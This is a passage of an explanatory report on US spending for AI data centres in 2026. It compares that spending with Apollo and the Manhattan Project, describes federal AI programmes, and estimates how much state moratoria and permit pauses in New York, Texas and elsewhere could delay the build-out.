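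That example is the land speed record. John Cobb drove at nearly 370 miles an hour in August 1939, before the Second World War stopped further attempts. He raised the record in 1947, but the next big advance came only in 1963, when Craig Breedlove drove a car with a jet engine. By the end of 1965 Breedlove had reached 600 miles an hour. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Even Breedlove's gains did not quite bring the record back to its pre-war trend, and another pause followed. Few people were spending much on the record, so a jet car might have appeared earlier if breaking it had been worth more.

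Optical cables show the expected pattern of a pause and then rapid recovery, but the pause came from a technical problem. The next generation of cables needed three improvements at once. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, the researcher could not find comparable costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that production had suddenly become cheaper.

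AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people leave for other fields, and the people are slow to return. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will also improve more slowly. Nuclear power fits most of this. Even its supporters, who hope lighter regulation would bring costs back to 1960s levels, don't expect them to fall to where that decade's trend would have put them by now.

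The search was limited, so "rare" is a safer conclusion than "never". Most of the several hundred graphs contain no pause imposed from outside, so they can't show what follows one. Looking for a full return to the old trend would also miss a smaller acceleration that made up a year or two. The collections cover costs and performance records better than scientific fields such as recombinant DNA, where work resumed quickly and nobody has measured the lost time well. Progress did jump in the land speed record, the only clear case in which a much better input was available but unused when the pause ended.

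## How the AI build-out compares with a government programme

Relative to the economy, American technology companies now spend several times as much each year as the government spent on Apollo or the Manhattan Project at their peaks. This spending is mostly on AI, and Congress provides hardly any of it. Most of the money goes on data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train AI models and run them for customers.

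### Money already spent

Four companies do most of the building: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans they gave investors in October and gets $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, up from about $640 billion in January. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.)

The companies had spent about $500 billion of that by the end of September. Fitzgerald's count is over $515 billion. A Turkish news report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. The two counts may differ because some analysts treat leased equipment as a purchase. The Turkish report also puts the four companies' operating cash flow for the nine months at $498 billion, so they were investing practically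 all of it.

These sums are only a rough guide to the cost of AI in the United States. They include spending abroad, Amazon's warehouses, and computers for ordinary cloud customers, but omit spending by developers who build data centres to rent out and by large firms such as Oracle and SpaceX. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh expects capital expenditure by the four companies and Oracle to exceed $800 billion in 2026, compared with about $97 billion in 2020.

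US GDP in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so the four companies' plans come to

$$\frac{\$730\ \text{billion}}{\$32{,}000\ \text{billion}} \approx 2.3\%$$

That is nearly six times the 0.4% of GDP that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took in their peak years. Goldman Sachs' estimate for AI investment in 2026 is lower, at 1.9%, possibly because it excludes foreign sites and warehouses. That would still be almost five times Apollo's peak share.

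### Ten trillion dollars by 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh projects spending of $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year, most of it not yet spent. He starts from the cost of a large AI campus that draws 200 megawatts. Its chips and other computing equipment cost $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

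He then estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032. The country has about 57 gigawatts now, according to CNA. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the new capacity would cost $7.5 trillion. He expects companies to spend the remaining $2.8 trillion by 2032 on another 118 gigawatts that would open later.

In his March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh projected $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year, for up to 200 gigawatts. He used the same cost per gigawatt as in September and slightly more capacity due by 2032, so the increase to $10.3 trillion seems to come entirely from adding early spending on projects due after 2032. Counting that spending is reasonable, because a half-built data centre still uses steel and labour, but owners could also drop these projects most easily. In March only 36 gigawatts were under construction.

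Spending would have to rise much further to reach the total. If all of the five largest companies' capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026 counted, it would contribute about $1.2 trillion. The remaining $9.1 trillion would require an average of $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice the 2026 rate. According to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular*, the consultancy Capital Economics expects spending of $1 trillion in 2027 but thinks construction will probably slow after that.

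| Figure | Amount | Covers | Spent or projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, January–September 2026 | $497bn to over $515bn | All capital expenditure, worldwide | Spent |
| Four companies, 2026 (Fitzgerald) | $720–740bn | All capital expenditure, worldwide | About two-thirds spent by September |
| Five companies, 2026 (Van Nieuwerburgh) | over $800bn | The same, with Oracle | Partly spent |
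| US build-out, 2025–32, March draft (Van Nieuwerburgh) | $8.2tn, 2.8% of GDP a year | Up to 200 GW of data centres, with chips and power | Mostly projected |
| US build-out, 2025–32, September draft (Van Nieuwerburgh) | $10.3tn, 3.63% of GDP a year | 183 GW, plus early spending on 118 GW more | Mostly projected |

### What the government pays for

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. Its top recommendation in November 2024 was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people. Congress has not created such a programme.

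The closest thing the AI build-out has to a government programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump set up by executive order in November 2025 and the Department of Energy runs. Its purpose is to apply AI to science, though officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes 12 larger ones, to which the department awarded $159 million in October 2026. One will simulate a fusion device, and another will look for ways to extract rare-earth elements. Some will train specialised models on scientific data, such as the structures of RNA molecules. None of the 12 will train a frontier model, the kind of large general-purpose system that OpenAI, Anthropic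 and Google compete to build.

About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. At their third-quarter 2026 pace, the four big companies spend that much in a little over two days.

Some of the support goes from the companies to the government. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists pledges of software and computing from 11 firms, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. In the Apollo programme, by contrast, NASA paid Boeing for rocket stages and Grumman for lunar landers.

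Congress has been reluctant to increase funding for Genesis. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee suggested a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. By late November 2026 Congress had not passed the 2027 appropriation, and the department was operating under a continuing resolution. Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". Congress could therefore end much of Genesis by not funding it, but frontier training would continue almost unaffected.

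The government's help with construction has come mainly through land and permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. The Department of Energy also chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, where private companies could build data centres. This can save developers time, but they still have to find the money, and they decide what to do with the computers.

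Trump announced the newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026, days after AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which must coordinate federal agencies and report within 120 days on AI's risks, on standards for advanced models and on the possible effects of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the reported charter also covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

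The force has no announced budget, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not work as a research laboratory. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress. Trump created the force, and a later president could easily dissolve it.

So none of these bodies directs or funds the training of frontier models. A secret government project is conceivable, since most of Congress didn't know about the atomic bomb while it was being built. But such a project would need an enormous number of chips from the same few suppliers, and enough electricity to attract attention.

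### What Apollo's share of GDP would buy

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked how large a training run a US national project could pay for. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. They imagined that the government would start the project, pool the private sector's chips, and spend about the same share of GDP as Apollo or the Manhattan Project did at its peak. They set that spending at 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year.

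The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that produce the model. Their calculation is

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times \$244\ \text{billion} \times (2.2\times10^{10}) \times (8.64\times10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}$$

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware and is unrelated to the 0.8% of GDP. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, assuming a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The next number is how many operations per second one dollar bought in 2025, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. The 0.4 is there because chips reach only 40% of their theoretical speed in practice, and the 2 is there because they can work twice as fast with less precise numbers.

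Berg and Ho checked the result against Nvidia's sales. If sales to American customers kept growing on trend, the US would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips, which they say could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 500 times the largest training run they knew of in July 2025, for xAI's Grok 3, and about two years ahead of the trend. They describe this estimate as about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but by their own numbers it is nearer 6,000 times.

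The $244 billion overstates Apollo's scale, because it comes from the 0.8% figure, which covers all of NASA and looks too high even for that. At the 0.4% that went to the Moon programme, the project would have $122 billion a year and the training run would be half as large, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The conclusion hardly changes, since either run would have been far larger than any that companies had done by mid-2025.

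The power estimate is more doubtful. Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations of over three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But they point out that utilities were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and they expect government backing to speed up construction.

Their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts depends heavily on chips becoming 40% more energy-efficient every year. At the power use they give for an H100 server, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts. Van Nieuwerburgh's costs also suggest a higher figure, since three years at $244 billion a year comes to $732 billion, enough to build about 18 gigawatts of data centres at $41 billion a gigawatt. The requirement may well be more than twice their estimate, and 18 gigawatts in one place would be extremely hard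 to supply in two or three years.

They also assume that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from nearby power stations, but the Act's requisition powers lapsed in 1953. A president could still give the project's orders priority, which would help it get turbines and transformers.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses. A war, for instance over Taiwan, might lead the government to start a national project, but it could also disrupt the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would push up prices. Engineers also have to test a very large training run with a series of smaller ones, each of which takes time, and Groves had much the same problem with experiments. Chips for a run 500 times larger might therefore arrive well before anybody knew how to use them properly.

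### What private companies spend by comparison

Private spending has since overtaken this hypothetical project. The four companies plan to spend almost exactly as much in 2026 alone as the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's project would spend over three years. But the companies are rivals, so nobody can put all of that money into one training run. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's computing power would give the largest project four or five times as much as it had, which means that no single project had more than about a quarter of the total.

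Each company also divides its chips among many jobs, such as serving paying customers, choosing advertisements, running experiments and training smaller models. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users. If that is right, the rest covers all their research and training, and one large run gets only part of it. So even with annual spending three times as high as in Epoch's scenario, the largest training run could be much smaller.

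### Who could cut off the money

AI has no single appropriation that Congress could refuse, as it did with the Super Collider.

The ownership of the data centres also matters. Meta began Hyperion, a project of around $30 billion with about two gigawatts of capacity, and then sold an 80% stake in it. Columbia Business School describes a Meta-linked project, apparently the same one, with roughly $27 billion of debt held through a chain of separate companies. Pension funds, infrastructure funds and private lenders increasingly own data centres and rent them to technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and mostly get their computing power through larger firms.

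If one AI company stopped training models, the owners of its data centres would look for another tenant, and a rival would probably take the space. When NASA cancelled the last Moon landings, by contrast, no other customer wanted its Saturn V rockets.

Private AI companies also have customers. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion a year, and Amazon's cloud business brought in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% on a year earlier. The companies don't need a vote in Congress to receive this money, and the businesses that pay it would have reason to object if somebody tried to turn the models off.

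But customers pay for only part of the build-out so far. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need revenue of $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the expected return on its investment. Revenue would have to grow about 80% a year from $100 billion to reach that. Capital Economics puts the necessary revenue at $2 trillion by the early 2030s and thinks even that very unlikely. By either estimate, the companies are building for customers they don't yet have.

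Borrowed money pays for much of the difference. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, says that in the third quarter of 2025 the largest technology firms invested more than they earned from operations for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh dates this to 2026, probably because he uses whole years and a particular group of five firms. According to Finance.ua, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together were $45.2 billion short after paying for their investments in the third quarter of 2026, whereas a year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over.

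Companies are selling bonds to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Morgan Stanley projects nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, about half of it funded with outside money, according to Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026).

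Debt makes the build-out easier to interrupt, because lenders can refuse the next loan within weeks. It also makes finished data centres harder to abandon. Their owners have to pay interest and their tenants have usually signed long leases, so everyone involved wants the chips working. A financial crash that stopped new construction could therefore leave an enormous amount of computing power in use, possibly at lower prices, and might not slow the training of models.

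The build-out also depends on foreign suppliers. Most of the advanced chips in American data centres come from factories in Taiwan, which rely on machines from the Netherlands. The Manhattan Project bought much of its uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, but it could stockpile the ore early. AI companies need new chips every year, so a foreign government or a war could slow the build-out in a way that no foreign government could have slowed Apollo.

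Stopping would also have an economic cost, although people disagree about its size. Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School that the country would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added only about 0.3 percentage points to economic growth in 2025, and that a 10% fall in spending would take about 0.1% off growth. The lower estimate is a more plausible guide to the direct cost of a halt, because much of the money goes on imported equipment and workers would find other jobs. But it leaves out the fall in share prices, which could well do more damage by making richer households spend less.

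### Arguments for and against a national project

A national project would give all this a single owner and, presumably, a budget. Its supporters have different reasons for wanting one. The US-China commission wanted to win a race. Berg and Ho do not recommend a project, but they support part of the commission's reasoning. They estimate that just pooling the existing chips would bring very large training runs forward by about a year.

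The other reason to nationalise AI is control. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist, argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI, which he regards as a weapon of mass destruction, should not belong to oligarchs. Congress could at least refuse to fund a public project, as it has refused many others. For somebody whose main aim is to be able to stop AI, this is probably the best argument for nationalising it.

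The Manhattan Project is a reason not to rely on Congress's power, since Congress knew too little about the project to use that power. A government that thought it was racing China would have the same reasons for secrecy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

A national project would also be a poor way to raise money, because companies are already spending about three times what Epoch's version would cost. It would instead concentrate resources by putting most of the country's chips into one training run. That would be the opposite of Groves's parallel development, and if the design were wrong, there would be no rival laboratory to fall back on.

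Another problem is that experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. A project to achieve it could be declared a success early or go on indefinitely, like the energy programmes of the 1970s.

Taking over the companies would be legally difficult too. Under the steel seizure ruling of 1952, a president would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The government would also have to compensate the owners of some of the most valuable businesses in the world and determine who owns which data centre.

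Townhall proposes redirecting the industry without government ownership. It calls for AI developers to commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving users, and for the outside evaluators from the White House accord to check that they do. It also calls for Trump to direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer before his term ends. The 75% commitment would leave less computing power for training at any given moment. But more paying users would bring in money for more chips, so the amount left for training could still grow.

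Townhall calls the cancer goal "very doable" and treats the companies' $2.4 billion of pledges as a down payment. The pledges equal about a third of 1% of what the four largest companies plan to spend in 2026. Cancer is also many diseases, and no single test would show that the goal had been met. Computing power might help researchers find drugs sooner, but trials in patients would still take years.

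## What has slowed the building of AI data centres

Every data centre needs land, permits, electricity, chips and money, and someone can refuse each of these, although no budget vote could end the AI build-out. In 2026 the governors of New York and Texas and dozens of local governments paused permits or grid connections. These pauses have delayed much less construction than the size of the affected plans suggests, partly because developers would never have built many of those projects anyway.

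### What a data centre needs and who can refuse it

Local governments decide what owners may build on their land. A council can reject a data centre, or declare a moratorium on all of them and renew it when it expires. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*.

State agencies issue most of the environmental permits that data centres need, such as those for air pollution and for rainwater running off construction sites. A governor can often order a pause in issuing these permits without the legislature, and the pause can last until the governor lifts it or a court blocks it.

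Congress, by contrast, has passed a law that shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Opponents of nuclear power had relied on that kind of lawsuit at Calvert Cliffs. The law also requires new data centres to have plans either to pay for their extra electricity demand or to build their own supply. It mainly changes federal reviews, so states and towns can probably still refuse their own permits.

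The local utility or grid operator can delay a connection for years while engineers study whether power lines and power stations can cope. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, had requests for an estimated 474 gigawatts by August 2026. That is more than five times the grid's record demand. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project* (Kern, 2026). Some developers evidently apply for several sites but intend to build on only one. A 2025 Texas law requires developers to disclose duplicate requests in the state, prove that they control the site and pay for most of the grid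 upgrades they need.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating their own power, usually from gas. About half of the capacity planned in Texas will be in data centres that generate at least some of their own power, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Developers who do this need turbines, which few companies make, and buyers of the largest models have recently had to wait several years. The developers also need an air permit, so the state can still stop them.

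No state controls the supply of chips. Nvidia and a few other designers decide which customers to serve first, and a war or an accident in Taiwan could delay every data centre builder until production recovered. Lenders can also refuse to lend at any time, and for as long as they doubt they will be repaid.

### New York

In April 2026, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium on new data centres. The bill would have paused those above 20 megawatts for about 18 months. Governor Janet Mills supported the general aim but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a project on the site of a closed mill in Jay, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*.

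New York's legislature followed on 4 June, passing a bill for a one-year moratorium on new permits for data centres, also above 20 megawatts. The bill would create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and, according to Facilities Dive, would impose some requirements on existing ones. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it and instead issued her own order on 14 July. A member of her administration said this was the quickest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

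Hochul's order is narrower. It pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless the state had accepted their applications as complete before 14 July. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) lists exemptions for data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order also doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead.

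The pause ends when a state department finishes an environmental study of the whole industry. The governor promised in a press release that the study would take no more than a year, but the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) points out that the order sets no deadline.

New York's order has little direct effect on the national build-out. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) puts the requests in the state's grid queue at nearly 12 gigawatts in May, about a fortieth of the Texas total. Developers were more worried that other states would copy the order. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) quotes one lobbyist as saying that "the real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent".

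Hochul had not acted on the bill by 23 November, and WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that she has until the end of the year. Legislators rallied on 2 December to press her to sign it, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026). If she signs, projects between 20 and 50 megawatts will have to wait too.

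### Texas

Governor Greg Abbott promoted Texas as the centre of AI development until opposition grew in an election year. On 3 August he ordered the utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data centre applying for a grid connection. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that no project could move forward until the audit was finished.

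The audit came as ERCOT was about to start studying large requests in batches. It had been studying them one at a time, and each new project could upset the assumptions behind studies already under way. ERCOT was due to send utilities a first classification of projects on 7 August but postponed it because of the audit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026).

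On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centres. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker, found that some construction permits were still going through. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automatic filing system, so staff had to review applications on paper. The groups also reported that the agency had sent preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects within days of Abbott's letter. His press secretary replied that the agency had approved no permits.

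Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the environmental agency resumed normal reviews about two weeks later. In his letter, he had told the agency to wait until ERCOT completed its review. But according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story published by La Nación, ERCOT had only finished gathering information about effects on local communities. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, the agency said it had resumed because the review was complete. That can't be right, because ERCOT was not due to report until 10 December. The first permit after the pause seems to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre in the far south of the state.

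The permit pause therefore lasted eight weeks. The pause on grid approvals has been longer. It will have lasted about four and a half months if the utility commission lifts it on 17 December, when it meets to discuss the audit. Neither pause stopped construction already under way. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came into use around 1 November.

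| Measure | Start | Applies to | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill | Passed in April | Over 20 MW | About 18 months | Governor vetoed it |
| New York bill | Passed on 4 June | Over 20 MW | One year | Governor has until the end of the year |
| New York order | 14 July | 50 MW or more, with incomplete state applications | Until a study is finished | In force |
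| Texas grid pause | 3 August | Data centres seeking an ERCOT connection | Until an audit is finished | In force |
| Texas permit pause | 21 September | State air and stormwater permits | Eight weeks | Over |
| New Texas pause | 19 January 2027 | All new data centres | Until new laws pass | Promised |
| New Mexico order | January 2027 | "Large-scale" projects | Until the state adopts rules | Promised |

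### The November elections

Data centres were an issue in many of the elections of 3 November. About three-quarters of voters opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to a poll in Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Only about a quarter called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress, well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living. A polling firm tracked 47 local referendums in 12 states, and voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting had finished.

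Democrats who had promised to restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. The day after the election, Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data-centre projects, published *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026). Cleanview found 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or already ordered a pause. Texas (88.4 gigawatts), Ohio (21.9) and Georgia (20.2) account for more than four-fifths of that capacity.

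Data Center Watch, a project of the security consultancy 10a Labs, found that 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported a ban or a moratorium. This may be higher than Cleanview's nine because it includes candidates who supported a pause without promising one. Rystad Energy's 77% is the share of capacity announced for 2027–2030 that is in states that will have Democratic governors, regardless of what those governors have promised. Most of those governors campaigned on making data centres pay for their grid costs.

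The pledges vary a lot. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in Texas on 19 January, wants a moratorium on all approvals until the state passes new laws, but Republicans still control the Texas Senate. Amy Acton in Ohio supports a "conditional moratorium", which would end for developers that use union labour and bring their own power. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by order. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia wants to pause all new construction. She may get more help than the other two, because Democrats also won control of the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia's main utility supplies data centres.

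In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised that on her first day she will sign an order pausing new large data centre projects until the state has rules for them. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are also drafting a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, and a bill that would make data centres pay their own energy costs, use clean energy and disclose their water use. A few Democrats want an outright ban. When some of them proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival".

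The state's biggest project is Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus that Oracle and OpenAI are already building near the Mexican border, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. A pause on new projects would probably not stop it, although one legislator drafting the rules says they could also apply to existing data centres.

### What a one-year pause could delay

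A pause on permits delays a project only if the developer needs a permit before the pause is over. Suppose the pause ends at date *E*, the agency then takes a time *P* to issue the permit, and the developer needs it by date *N*. The delay is

$$\max(0,\; E + P - N)$$

With a one-year pause from January 2027 and two months of processing, permits would start to arrive in March 2028. A developer who had planned to start in April 2027 would lose 11 months. Developers who had planned to start in April 2028, or who already had a permit, would lose no time.

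This is why Rystad's estimates are so much lower than Cleanview's 158.6 gigawatts. Rystad expects developers to build only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027–2030. It counts projects as delayed if they open at least three months late.

| What happens in Texas | Capacity delayed |
|---|---|
| No new pause | About 1 GW nationwide |
| New pause from January until rules take effect in September 2027 | About 3 GW |
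| The same pause, with agencies taking six to eight months to issue permits afterwards | About 7 GW |
| Pauses last a further year | Over 10 GW |

Even in the last case, the country would have about 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177. Rystad expects an average of about 30 gigawatts of new capacity a year, so the difference is about three months of building. It also expects slow construction alone to delay nearly a third of the capacity due in 2027–28, far more than the pauses would.

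A one-year pause in every state would matter more. Rystad says 16% of the planned capacity it expects still needs approval. If that holds for the whole 121 gigawatts, about 19 gigawatts could be late, some of it by nearly a year.

Cleanview counts 56.7 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in the US, roughly as much as is now operating. So if every state stopped approving new data centres now, builders could still about double the country's capacity by finishing those they had started. Owners could also do much more computing with the same electricity by putting newer, more energy-efficient chips into existing buildings.

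Rystad's forecast is probably too optimistic about what happens after a pause. Rystad gives speculative projects little or no weight, so a pause can hardly delay them in its model, and it assumes that developers eventually build every delayed project. Some may never open, for instance because a tenant will not wait an extra year. Many of the reactors that utilities postponed in 1974 never opened. The time agencies would take to clear a backlog is also hard to predict, and it alone more than doubles the delay in Rystad's main case.

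Announcing a pause in advance weakens it. Texas developers know when Hinojosa takes office, and Rystad notes that some now have reason to apply early for the stormwater permit that lets them clear land. If enough do, a new pause might delay only half as much capacity.

### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

A town that refuses a data centre may only push it to a nearby site, much as Memphis's motorway was rerouted around the city. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted against annexing the site of a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer continued the project in the surrounding county, outside the city's control, and changed the cooling system to use much less water. That October, Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby.

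Two examples can't show how common this is, and nobody seems to have followed a large group of blocked projects to see what became of them. By one widely reported estimate, opponents blocked or delayed $156 billion of projects in 2025. But that total counts a project that opens late the same as one that never opens, and it can't show whether a company that lost one site spent the same money at another.

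Moving to another state is harder than moving to another town, because the developer has to find new land and join a different grid queue. But about half of the capacity that Rystad expects but developers haven't started is in states that remain open, with no statewide pause and no change of regulator, including Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana. Morgan Stanley thinks new state rules could divide the country into areas that accept data centres and areas that don't. A few of the open states are becoming less welcoming. In August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said his administration would stop giving data centres priority for construction permits, according to Fortune.

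The duplicate requests in Texas suggest that some companies prepare for refusals by keeping several sites available. A local ban may cost these companies only what they paid for an option on some farmland, but it costs them much more if they have already ordered equipment for that site.

### Money as a separate brake

Investors may already have started to worry about the build-out. On 5 November the Nasdaq share index, which contains many AI companies, closed 11% below its record. Associated Press attributes the fall to fears that construction would slow because borrowing was becoming more expensive. The election was two days earlier, so worries about new restrictions may also have contributed.

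The largest companies are more exposed to this than they were a few years ago, because their investments now leave them little spare cash. But a modest rise in interest rates would probably not stop them from building. If the owner of the $8.2 billion, 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes borrowed the whole amount, two extra percentage points of interest would add $164 million a year, far less than the $1.1 billion a year needed to replace its $5.6 billion of computing equipment every five years. An owner with a reliable tenant could afford the extra interest, but one whose lenders refused to renew a loan might have to stop at once.

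New rules for grid connections also slow building, partly by making projects harder to finance. In Virginia, large customers that sign contracts from January 2027 will have to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 200-megawatt campus, that is up to $300 million, less than 4% of the full cost. Microsoft could easily provide this, but a small developer with land and no tenant probably couldn't. Rystad thinks these rules will have a greater lasting effect than moratoria. Such terms already apply in states with over half of planned capacity, and both parties support them.

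Arizona, Illinois and Ohio have also frozen tax incentives for data centres. This raises developers' costs but doesn't ban construction, so it's most likely to affect projects that were barely profitable.

### Moratoria and oversight

New York's order covers any 50-megawatt data centre that is not exempt, whether its computers train AI models or store bank records. A much larger campus that already has its permits can carry on, and no official has to check what its owner is training. For people worried about what AI systems can do, this kind of moratorium is a poor substitute for oversight. It is much better suited to concerns about water, noise and electricity bills, which most of the local campaigns have been about.

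Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, also opposes a blanket moratorium, which he says would hand AI to China. An industry association warns that towns will lose tax revenue. Abilene expects about $30 million a year from its Stargate campus, even after a tax reduction. The promised jobs are less certain. Oracle's representatives have spoken of 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

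Politicians can also use a pause to avoid making rules. The Business Journal (2026) reported that Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner of Texas, called Abbott's audit "all hat and no cattle" because it did not change the law. The permit pause ended within two weeks of the election, before anyone had published the audit or passed new rules.

Supporters of moratoria reply that data centres are very hard to regulate once they are built. Carrie Hamblen, a New Mexico state senator, says developers are hurrying into communities because no laws apply to them yet. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a national moratorium with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wants time to understand AI's effects on jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and what he calls "existential threats".

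The Texas audit gives this reply some support. The state had struggled to find out how much water data centres used. When Abbott made a grid connection depend on answering, 95% of the projects responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But the public will learn less than the regulators. By 3 December, only six of the more than 400 projects had indicated that they would let ERCOT publish their individual answers, and ERCOT won't name those that refuse.

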